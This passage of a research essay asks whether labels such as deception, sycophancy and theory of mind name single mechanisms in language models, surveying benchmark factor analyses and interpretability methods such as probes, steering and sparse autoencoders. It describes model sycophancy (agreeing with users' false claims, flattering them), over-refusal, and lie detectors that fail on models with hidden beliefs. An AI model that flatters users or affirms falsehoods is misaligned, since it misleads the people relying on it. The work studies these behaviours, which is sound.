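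Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of models. According to its summary, the median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Its methods paragraph reverses the two figures, but the summary's order fits Epoch AI's remark that correlations across categories are nearly as high as those within them.

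The median correlation is 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories, and the gap gives a rough idea of how much a category label adds. If every test depended on one general factor and one unrelated factor for its category, tests from different categories would correlate only through the general factor. That factor would then account for 68% of a typical test's variance, and the category factor would account for another 11%. This is only an illustration, since it treats medians as if they came from identical tests. Some pairs of benchmarks in the comparison also share as few as five models. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models with a wide range of release dates will correlate with almost anything, because a model from 2019 scores lower than a model from 2025 on every test.

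Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to benchmark scores. The first component, general capability, explains about half of the variance. The second explains only slightly more than would be expected by chance. It separates models that are good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile, and the models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The second component is therefore closer to a company's priorities than to a psychological skill.

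The group's single-number capability index is based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). They fitted one capability value for each of 179 models and a difficulty and slope for each of 38 benchmarks. They say that one number cannot capture everything a model can do, and their prediction errors show where it fails. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that includes images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Still, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

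None of this rules out narrower abilities. Haznitrama and colleagues looked for them by pairing tests that should require the same mental ability. Scores on a visual pattern puzzle correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract patterns, and at only 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks. Campbell and Fiske asked for this combination of high and low correlations, but the 0.87 comes from six models. Two other pairs, one for tracking changing information and one for switching between rules, correlated at 0.43 and 0.24 across ten models, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

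### Is the general factor just model size?

Language models differ in size far more than people's brains do, and larger models do better on most tests. Kearns suspects that the general factor is little more than a stand-in for size, measured in parameters. If so, it would be a mistake to treat it as an ability.

He tested the idea on 4,395 openly available models, with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, and 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of objects as people swap them. The task called "Web of lies" is a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth, which a model can solve without being good at lying.

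The scores correlated at 0.64 on average. In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and model size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then built what he calls a structured capabilities model, which both adds size as an influence on the factors and transforms the scores. Raw scores bunch up near chance and near 100%, and the transformation, a version of the logit, stretches both ends. On a task with two options, for example, 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score and becomes 0, while 95% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 3.9. In this model, the dominant factor split into two large factors and a smaller one. Kearns concludes that explicitly including size shows the general factor to be illusory.

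His own results point to a different cause, because he also ran the transformed scores without the size term:

| Scores | Size term | Shares of the three largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The factor had already split before the model included size, so the split must come from the change of scale. Adding size improved two measures that favor simple models, but it slightly worsened the overall fit.

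A more direct check is to subtract the part of each score that model size predicts. When Kearns did this, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, which is still about half of the total variance in the 19 tasks. Size therefore explains part of the general factor, but most of it remains. The remainder need not be a mental ability either. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text, and better training could raise every score at once.

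The split is also compatible with a general factor. All three of the larger factors rise with model size, so they almost certainly correlate with one another, and correlated factors can share a general factor. Kearns describes the first as simple counting, parsing and sentiment detection, the second as reasoning and an intuitive sense of meaning, and the third as keeping track of several steps. He also finds that each appears at a larger model size than the one before. The factors may therefore sort the tasks partly by difficulty, which would explain why recommending films is grouped with counting objects.

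As further support, Kearns tested how well his method predicts scores on a task it hasn't seen. For each of the 19 tasks, he estimated models' capabilities from the other 18, fitted the relationship between those capabilities and the task's scores on the lowest-scoring 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. His method had an average squared error of 1.16, against 1.47 for a rival method based on principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. It beat the rival on 12 tasks, but the difference in error was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task about the order of events. The comparison with size is more informative, because both methods that used scores on other tasks predicted much better than size alone.

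### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. On five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the next six months. On four benchmarks, the share was 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. He attributes the decline to companies moving away from a common approach of training larger networks on more data.

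The 92% and 77% figures each come from only seven models, and the 64% figure from only four. With seven models, an observed correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.46 to 0.99, so a fall of 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Parallel analysis did not support a second factor in any period where Krakauer could run it, which was not possible with four models.

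Krakauer also reports that, after he removed the first component, most of the remaining correlations among the five benchmarks were negative. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another, but much of the pattern results from the arithmetic of removing the component. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in it, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. The remaining scores then add up to about zero for each model, so a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. This would make the average correlation roughly −1/4 even if there were no trade-off, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

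His correction for time is more useful. Across all 19 models with complete scores, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, and it still accounted for 77% after he removed the steady improvement that comes with later release dates. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the general factor.

### What happens with safety labels?

Most of these batteries consist of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Desai and colleagues, by contrast, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them concerned with safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks with different capability labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", often agreed as closely as benchmarks with the same capability label. Benchmarks with the same safety label often agreed only weakly.

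In some cases, a benchmark's format affected its correlations more than its subject did, as Campbell and Fiske had feared. Some benchmarks also seemed to measure something other than what they were named for. BBQ is meant to measure social bias, but its accuracy scores correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues had already found in 2023 that BBQ grouped with reasoning tasks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

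Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran a factor analysis on eight safety benchmarks and 134 models. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. They chose three factors, which together explained 77%, and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful, so benchmarks for "safety" and "over-refusal" measured opposite ends of one tendency, refusal strictness. This factor had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01).

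The third factor may reflect how answers are scored more than what the benchmarks test. It rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by searching them for set phrases. AdvBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so by subject it belongs with the benchmarks on the first factor.

The truthfulness factor shows how much a factor's meaning depends on which other tests are in the battery. It rests largely on TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Among safety tests, TruthfulQA looks like a measure of honesty, but when Burnell and colleagues included it among tests of knowledge and reasoning, it loaded on the reasoning factor, along with school mathematics. Neither result is strong evidence about deception, since a model can repeat a misconception because it doesn't know better.

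The evidence is even less clear for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines the scores of 18 models on agent-safety benchmarks. The first component accounted for 48.7% of the variance, but it put one safety benchmark at the opposite end from two others and changed when the researchers left out Meta's models. When they used rankings instead of scores, parallel analysis supported no factor. They declined to infer that a general "safety" factor exists.

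The evidence is better for at least one everyday psychological word, "creativity". *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a single creativity factor that explains 81.5% of the variance across 83 models and six domains, and that remained after the researchers statistically controlled for fluid reasoning. The same kind of check would be right for "deception". But fluid reasoning is narrower than general capability, so whatever else makes a model good at most tasks could still explain some of the creativity factor.

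Searches found no factor analysis that includes tests of deception, persuasion or theory of mind, so we don't know whether these three labels pass the covariation test, at least by the standard method. The nearest older work is *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024), which compared safety benchmarks with a general capability score. According to Desai and colleagues, it found that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as general capability does. A deception benchmark could easily do the same.

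One result hints that theory of mind might be separate from other skills. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) reports that reading comprehension improved across a series of openly available models without a comparable improvement in theory of mind. But the same pattern would appear if the theory-of-mind tests were harder.

Deception would raise a further difficulty, because a model can fail a deception test either because it cannot deceive or because its training has made it unwilling to. If some tests mostly measure ability and others mostly measure willingness, their scores may correlate weakly even if they depend on a single skill. Scores could also agree because of strictness rather than skill, since a strict model might refuse to deceive in every test.

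### From a factor to a mechanism

Even if someone found a clear deception factor, it would not by itself show that deception has its own mechanism inside the models, because very different causes can produce the same correlations. Psychologists have argued about this kind of inference since they began using factors.

Godfrey Thomson gave the classic counterexample in 1916. In his sampling theory, the mind has many small, independent processes, and each test draws on a large selection of them. If there are 100 processes and each test uses 60 at random, any two tests will share about 36, and their scores will correlate at 36/60 = 0.6. A factor analysis of ten such tests would find one general factor with loadings of about 0.77, and the first principal component would account for 64% of the variance. These figures are close to those for language models, yet nothing in the example corresponds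 to a general ability. Similarly, if deception tests all drew on a similar selection of processes, their scores would produce a deception factor even if the model had no deception mechanism.

Another explanation is mutualism, in which abilities begin separately and help one another grow. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary reads more and so learns more words. The abilities become correlated without having a common cause. Krakauer mentions both theories as ways to accept the general factor as a statistical regularity while denying that it causes anything. On these views, the general factor is like a stock-market index, which summarizes share prices but doesn't set them.

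Companies may also cause the correlations between language models' scores. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but customers want all of them, so well-funded companies improve them together. Epoch AI treats the Claude-like second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It argues that companies' heavy spending on specialized training data also supports the contingent world, though specialized training may still improve performance on other tasks.

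Persuasion and theory of mind could be contingently related. A company that wants a pleasant and effective assistant may train it to write convincingly and, separately, to notice what users want. Scores on the two would then rise together across models, and an evaluator might take one as a sign of the other. The correlation would no longer hold once a developer trained for only one of them.

Factor analysis also assumes something like a sample of separate individuals, and AI models don't fit that assumption. Krakauer points out that developers design new models to improve on earlier ones, train models on overlapping text and optimize them for known benchmarks. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. Public leaderboards also include many near-copies, so Ilić and Gignac discarded most of their models. Kearns kept all 4,395 of his, so his effective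 sample is probably much smaller than that.

The most basic limit is that these methods measure differences between models, while a claim about mechanism concerns what happens inside one model. Laptops with better screens tend to have faster processors, because expensive laptops have both. A factor analysis of laptop reviews would therefore find a strong general factor, but that would be no reason to think the screen and the processor share parts.

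Factor analysis can also miss a real mechanism, because it detects only what varies between models. If every model in a sample had the same machinery for tracking what people believe, and it worked equally well in all of them, it would contribute nothing to the differences in their scores. No factor would correspond to it, even if disabling it would make every model fail every theory-of-mind test.

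## How can one tell from a model's activations whether a label names one thing?

Researchers have to look inside a model to find machinery that all models share. Unlike neuroscientists, they can record every activation, change any of them and run the same text again. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), it aims to find the circuit, or part of the network, that causes a behaviour on some task, and to work out what that circuit computes. The shared-mechanism and selectivity tests depend on its methods.

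### Reading activations with a linear probe

In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, a token's activations are 4,096 numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a way of combining the numbers into one score.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a direction matching some label. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this form to separate true statements from false ones:

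$$p = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for one statement, $\mu$ is the average list over all the training statements, and $w$ is the direction. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ until $p$ is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. In a simpler method that needs no training, researchers average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. If true statements average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), so only the first number distinguishes the two groups.

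Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

A probe with 4,096 adjustable numbers can split a few hundred examples into almost any two groups, even random ones, so researchers have to test it on new examples and compare it with a probe trained on shuffled labels. If its AUC is high on the new examples and well above that of the shuffled-label probe, the information is present in the activations, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. For instance, a model's activations may encode whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman without affecting whether the model writes "is" or "are".

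### Changing activations

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses it. In the best-known case, Anthropic researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer, including one about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, list three checks that the direction passed. It responded to the bridge (sensitivity), its strongest responses were only to the bridge (specificity), and changing it changed the output (causal efficacy).

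Steering shows that pushing a model's activations in some direction is enough to produce a behaviour. It doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour that way, because a strong push can put the activations into a state that no ordinary text would produce.

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, avoids arbitrary pushes by copying activations from another input. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. Adding 27 and 64 gives 91 and requires carrying a ten, while adding 18 and 11 gives 29 without a carry. If some part of the activations records only whether to carry, copying that part from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 81. Copying a whole layer might instead make the model answer 29, which would show only that the layer contained everything needed for the answer.

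Ablation means disabling something in a model and checking what stops working. Researchers can switch off attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, or remove a direction $u$ of length 1 by subtracting $(h \cdot u)\,u$ from the activation vector $h$. Millière and Buckner cite a study in which erasing information about singular and plural made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is evidence that the model needed that information. A null result is harder to interpret because networks often have backups that compensate for the missing part. Damage can also be too general to be informative, since a model that can no longer write grammatical English will also fail tests of deception.

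### Searching for a subspace

A variable such as "carry" may be spread thinly over thousands of activations. Distributed alignment search looks for a small set of directions, called a subspace, that behaves as the variable should. The researcher first uses a hypothesis about the algorithm to work out what the answer should be after a swap, such as 81 in the example above. The procedure, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it, then rotates the activations for both inputs, copies a few rotated coordinates from one to the other, rotates back, and lets the model finish. A computer adjusts the rotation until the model's answers match the predictions as often as possible. The share of matches on new pairs of inputs is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

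High accuracy shows that the subspace can control the output as the hypothesis predicts. But the computer has searched an enormous number of rotations for one that gives this result, and it may have found one that controls the output through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

### Why a double dissociation is stronger evidence than a working probe

None of these methods is enough by itself to tell whether a label names one thing. Suppose agreeing with the user shifts a model's first activation by 2, and praising the user shifts its second activation by 2. A researcher labels both behaviours "sycophantic". Half of the sycophantic examples are at (2, 0), half are at (0, 2), and the ordinary replies are at (0, 0). The difference between the averages is (1, 1). Every sycophantic example scores 2 along this direction and every ordinary reply scores 0, so the AUC is a perfect 1.0. Steering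 along (1, 1) also increases both behaviours. The probe and the steering direction for "sycophancy" both work, even though the two behaviours are unrelated.

Finding two different directions isn't enough to show that a label covers two things either. A probe for lies about geography will differ somewhat from a probe for lies about medicine, if only because the topics differ.

Intervening on one behaviour and checking whether the other changes is more informative. The patient H.M., who could no longer retain new facts but could still learn new skills, is an example of a dissociation. His case alone could still be explained by damage to a single memory system, if retaining facts is more demanding than learning skills and so is affected first. A second patient with the opposite pattern would rule out that explanation, because retaining facts would have to be both more and less demanding than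 learning skills. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation. In a model, the equivalent is one intervention that changes behaviour A but not B, and another that changes B but not A.

A double dissociation shows that each of two behaviours depends on something the other doesn't need, but the two may still have a great deal in common. Similarly, removing the bulb from either of two lamps leaves the other lit, even if both lamps depend on the same fuse.

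### Sycophancy as a worked example

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim. In genuine agreement, it repeats a true one. In sycophantic praise, it flatters the user, whether or not the claim is right. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model agrees and calls the user brilliant, the reply counts as both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

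The researchers built nine datasets, one of simple arithmetic and eight of simple facts, such as which country a city is in. They independently varied whether the claim was true and whether praise was present. To rule out cases where the model agreed because it didn't know the answer, they kept only questions it answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer.

The researchers' main model was Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. They took a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour and compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity between the two kinds of agreement was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. It had fallen to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The similarity between praise and each kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 throughout. Four other models showed a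 similar pattern.

They then steered each behaviour in three of the models. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
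| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

A further check was to remove the subspace for one behaviour, then try to detect that behaviour and the others. In later layers, detection fell to chance only for the behaviour whose subspace had been removed.

The double dissociation between sycophantic agreement and praise is convincing, because steering towards either one did little to increase the other. The separation is least clear for praise in Llama-3.1-8B.

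The evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate is weaker, because before steering, the model already agreed with nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Even if the model had a single mechanism for agreeing with users, steering it could therefore appear to change each kind of agreement separately. Strengthening the mechanism could only increase agreement with false claims, since agreement with true ones was already near its maximum, and weakening it could only reduce agreement with true claims.

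A harder test largely avoids this problem. On questions about popular misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its replies before any steering, so steering could raise or lower sycophantic agreement. Steering was still selective, but less than in the earlier test. Steering along the sycophantic-agreement direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as the next most affected behaviour. For genuine agreement, the ratio was 2.9. In longer conversations where users kept pressing a false belief, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. But the two directions had similar effects on how often the model reversed its position (0.14 and 0.10 more reversals).

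So a single agreement dial is unlikely, but this doesn't mean that sycophantic agreement has a mechanism of its own. The model could have one general signal for agreeing, of strength $A$, and another for whether its answer is true, of strength $T$. If right and wrong replies of both kinds are equally common, the direction for sycophantic agreement will be proportional to $(A, -T)$ and the direction for genuine agreement to $(A, T)$. Their cosine similarity is then

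$$\frac{A^2 - T^2}{A^2 + T^2}$$

This is close to 1 in layers that represent only agreement, and close to 0 where the two signals are equally strong, much as Vennemeyer and colleagues observed. Pushing along $(A, -T)$ would promote agreement with false claims, while for true claims the two parts of the push would roughly cancel. On this reading, "sycophantic agreement" is a useful name for a combination of two signals that the model also uses elsewhere. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

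### Separate representations with shared circuits

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by apparent motive instead. They presented Google's Gemma-2-9B with 948 situations involving social pressure, each under four instructions. Three instructions gave the model a character who agrees with people, one out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. The fourth was neutral.

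An AI judge that saw only the replies identified the condition 57.8% of the time. Linear probes on the activations identified it every time from layer 14 onwards, but the instructions differed between conditions, so the probes might have been detecting traces of the instructions' wording. Jain and colleagues therefore removed the characters and used situations that would invite each kind of agreement. Probes still reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. The researchers acknowledge that this result may also reflect regularities in the text rather than anything like a motive.

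In their interventions, adding eight directions to a neutral run recovered 98% of the behavioural shift for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. But removing the directions from a sycophantic run changed the output less than 7% as much as disabling the whole layer did. The directions were therefore often sufficient to produce the behaviour but not necessary for it. The modes were easiest to tell apart at layer 18, but the same removal had about 80 times more effect a few layers later.

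The paper's detailed results show that the three modes largely share attention circuits, although its abstract describes the circuits as distinct. Of the 96 attention heads tested, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other two modes. None mattered specifically for conflict avoidance or approval-seeking, even though approval-seeking had the most compact representation. Because only warmth had specific heads (a single dissociation), agreement out of warmth might simply be easier to disrupt. Disabling all the most important warmth heads together produced less than 5% of the effect of disabling the layer.

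Whether the modes "share a mechanism" therefore depends on the level of detail, as Craver's argument about the hippocampus would suggest. A probe can pick out approval-seeking, so someone who wants to monitor it can treat it as separate. But disabling the attention heads tested here wouldn't remove approval-seeking alone, because the other modes need the same heads.

### Do researchers only find the categories they look for?

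In all these experiments, people chose the labels first. A model might sort its inputs differently, and a probe for a human category would then be misleading.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports on a small language model trained only on lists of legal moves in Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs and capture each other's by turning them over. Nobody gave the model the rules or told it that there was a board. Linear probes did poorly at reading the state of the board from the model's activations, while more flexible, non-linear probes did well, which suggested that the model stored the board in a complicated form.

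In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, because the model predicts moves for both players in turn.

| Probe | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
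| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

A rule that always guessed the most common state of each square at that point in the game was 61.8% accurate. The linear probe for colour failed because a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so no fixed direction can represent "black". *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that the same is true of chess-playing models.

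A mediocre probe for "deception" could be misleading in the same way, if the model tracks something close to deception that people would describe differently. Interventions can test a proposed category, though only one that somebody has thought of. Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction to flip a disc, then checked whether the model predicted the moves that were legal on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, so the new labels matched something that the model used. But late in the game, the model often settled on legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable, so it probably also had a second, simpler way of finding them.

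### Truth directions

A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" can be nearly perfect at telling whether other statements of that form are true. But Levinstein and Herrmann showed that such probes can fail on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", as Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain in *Truth is Universal*. A probe that fails when statements are negated is very unlikely to be detecting truth.

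*Truth is Universal* traces the failure to a two-dimensional subspace. One direction separates true from false in every sentence, while the other also separates them but reverses when the sentence contains a negation. A probe trained only on sentences without negation can't separate the two directions, so it learns a mixture. On negated sentences, the two parts of the mixture shift the probe's score in opposite ways, and if the reversing part is stronger, the probe ranks false statements above true ones.

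Poulis and colleagues found this in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, the AUC on negated sentences was close to 0, so the probe was reliably wrong. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated. The two-dimensional subspace therefore seems to be an intermediate stage in the computation rather than the model's final way of representing truth.

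This is progress, because researchers explained a failure and could then predict where it would occur. But the result holds mainly for simple facts. In arithmetic and in tasks that require counting, truth becomes readable only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts transfer poorly. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes generally fail on new tasks and concludes that models have no universal truth signal. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success depends more on the model than on the type of probe. Lie detectors have a similar problem. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found that detectors that read activations did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

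### Can an alignment map fit anything?

Distributed alignment search normally uses a rotation to map a network's activations to an algorithm's variables, but the underlying theory doesn't require the map to be a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The main conditions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that its activations can be set to produce any possible output. A perfect match can therefore come from computation in the map rather than in the network.

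Their experiments went further than the proof. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name the recipient, "Juana". Non-linear maps matched a simple algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy to language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this restriction some support, noting that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. Another reply is to test the map on unfamiliar material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed.

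But linear maps can also mislead. In their 2026 experiments on addition, Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to control carrying. Ablating it only reduced the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. The search had combined two unrelated directions, one along which activations differed between sums with and without a carry, and one that happened to push answers up or down by ten. They call the result a parasite feature. With the same method, they made it look as though the sex of a sentence's subject determined whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule no competent model of English would follow.

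A search for a "deception" variable could likewise combine a direction that responds to talk of lying with a separate one that makes answers false. Researchers can test whether the model needs the combined subspace, though this test is imperfect because backup components may compensate when the subspace is removed. They can also measure the angle between the two directions. When Sutter and colleagues studied real subject-verb agreement, the direction that distinguished the inputs lined up with the one that changed the output. In the parasitic cases, where the search had joined unrelated directions, the two were at right angles.

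### Letting the model's own groupings emerge

Sparse autoencoders are the most popular way of finding categories without choosing them first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another model's activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. It also learns the dictionary, with a penalty for using many entries at once. Afterwards, people look at which texts activate each entry. The Golden Gate Bridge direction came from a sparse autoencoder.

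In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt researchers' hope that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true units. They compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. When they moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction of the model's activations, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. Others duplicated or combined entries it already had.

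Entries combine because the penalty favours using fewer of them at once. A small dictionary might have three entries for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can have nine entries, one for each coloured shape, and describe the same square with one. The entries in a larger dictionary are therefore not necessarily more basic. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary itself, an entry for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Whether "deception" appears as one entry or ten could similarly depend on the dictionary size someone chose. Leask and colleagues still consider sparse autoencoders useful, and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task.

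In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and colleagues computed a gradient for each token that a small language model predicted well. The gradient gives the change to every weight that would improve the prediction. If similar changes to the same weights would improve two predictions, the predictions probably rely on the same parts of the network. The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to group predictions with similar gradients. Two of the groups were categories that a psychologist would not have proposed, namely continuing a numbered sequence and starting a new line in text of a fixed width.

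Jain and colleagues also used clustering in 2026, but on activations. Given no labels, their algorithm sorted the replies into four groups that perfectly matched the three sycophantic characters and the neutral condition. However, they had written four kinds of instruction and asked for four groups, so the clusters may reflect the experiment's design more than the model's own way of dividing up sycophancy. A stronger test would mix lies, flattery, fiction, sales talk and ordinary answers on the same subjects, vary the number of groups, and check whether any group corresponded to "deception".

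## Does reasoning about people use different parts of a model from other reasoning?

Neuroscientists asked this question about human brains long before language models existed. In people, theory of mind meets one of the four tests fairly well and another poorly. Thinking about other people's thoughts activates much the same brain regions in most people, which suggests a shared mechanism. But people who do well on one theory-of-mind task often don't do well on others, so covariation is weak.

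### One brain network, many weakly related tests

In the classic false-belief task, children hear that Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves, and that Anne then moves it to a box. They have to say where Sally will look for it. Four-year-olds choose the basket, but younger children consistently choose the box, where the ball really is.

Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, scanned adults while they read stories about false beliefs and stories about false photographs, in which a photograph or map no longer matches the world. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep an outdated representation separate from the facts, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind. A region on each side of the brain, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, was more active during the false-belief stories. Difficulty is unlikely to explain this, because participants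 took slightly longer on the photograph stories. The region also responded no more to descriptions of people's looks than to descriptions of objects, so the presence of a person wasn't enough to activate it.

Researchers now use this comparison as a functional localizer, a pair of closely matched sets of stimuli, only one of which requires a particular skill. Any region that responds more to that set is a candidate for carrying out the skill. Saxe (2010) recalls that laboratories in different countries, with different tasks and scanners, all found basically the same brain regions. Koster-Hale and Saxe (2013) call this consistency astonishing, because most research on higher-level thought finds small effects that vary from person to person.

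It is less certain how selective the regions are. Mitchell, in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, disputes that the right-hand region is used only for thinking about minds. Triantafyllou, Brown and colleagues, in *Distinct regions of right temporo-parietal junction*, report two neighbouring regions there, one for theory of mind and one for attention.

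The regions also don't cover everything that people call theory of mind. Saxe and Powell (2006), in *It's the Thought That Counts*, gave 12 adults stories about a character's thoughts, bodily sensations (such as hunger) or appearance. The regions on both sides of the brain responded far more to thoughts than to sensations or appearance. Sensations activated a different area nearby, and part of the frontal lobe responded about equally to all three. Saxe and Powell concluded that thinking about beliefs has a separate mechanism from thinking about simpler inner states, which children understand earlier.

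The evidence from correlations between test scores is less tidy. Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave various theory-of-mind tasks to preschoolers, schoolchildren and adults. The scores hardly correlated in any of the three groups, which is surprising if theory of mind is one skill. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* points out that even a simple false-belief story involves several connected ideas: Sally wants her ball, remembers seeing it in the basket, and will be disappointed when she looks there and finds it gone. Someone who understands these connections should do better on many different tasks.

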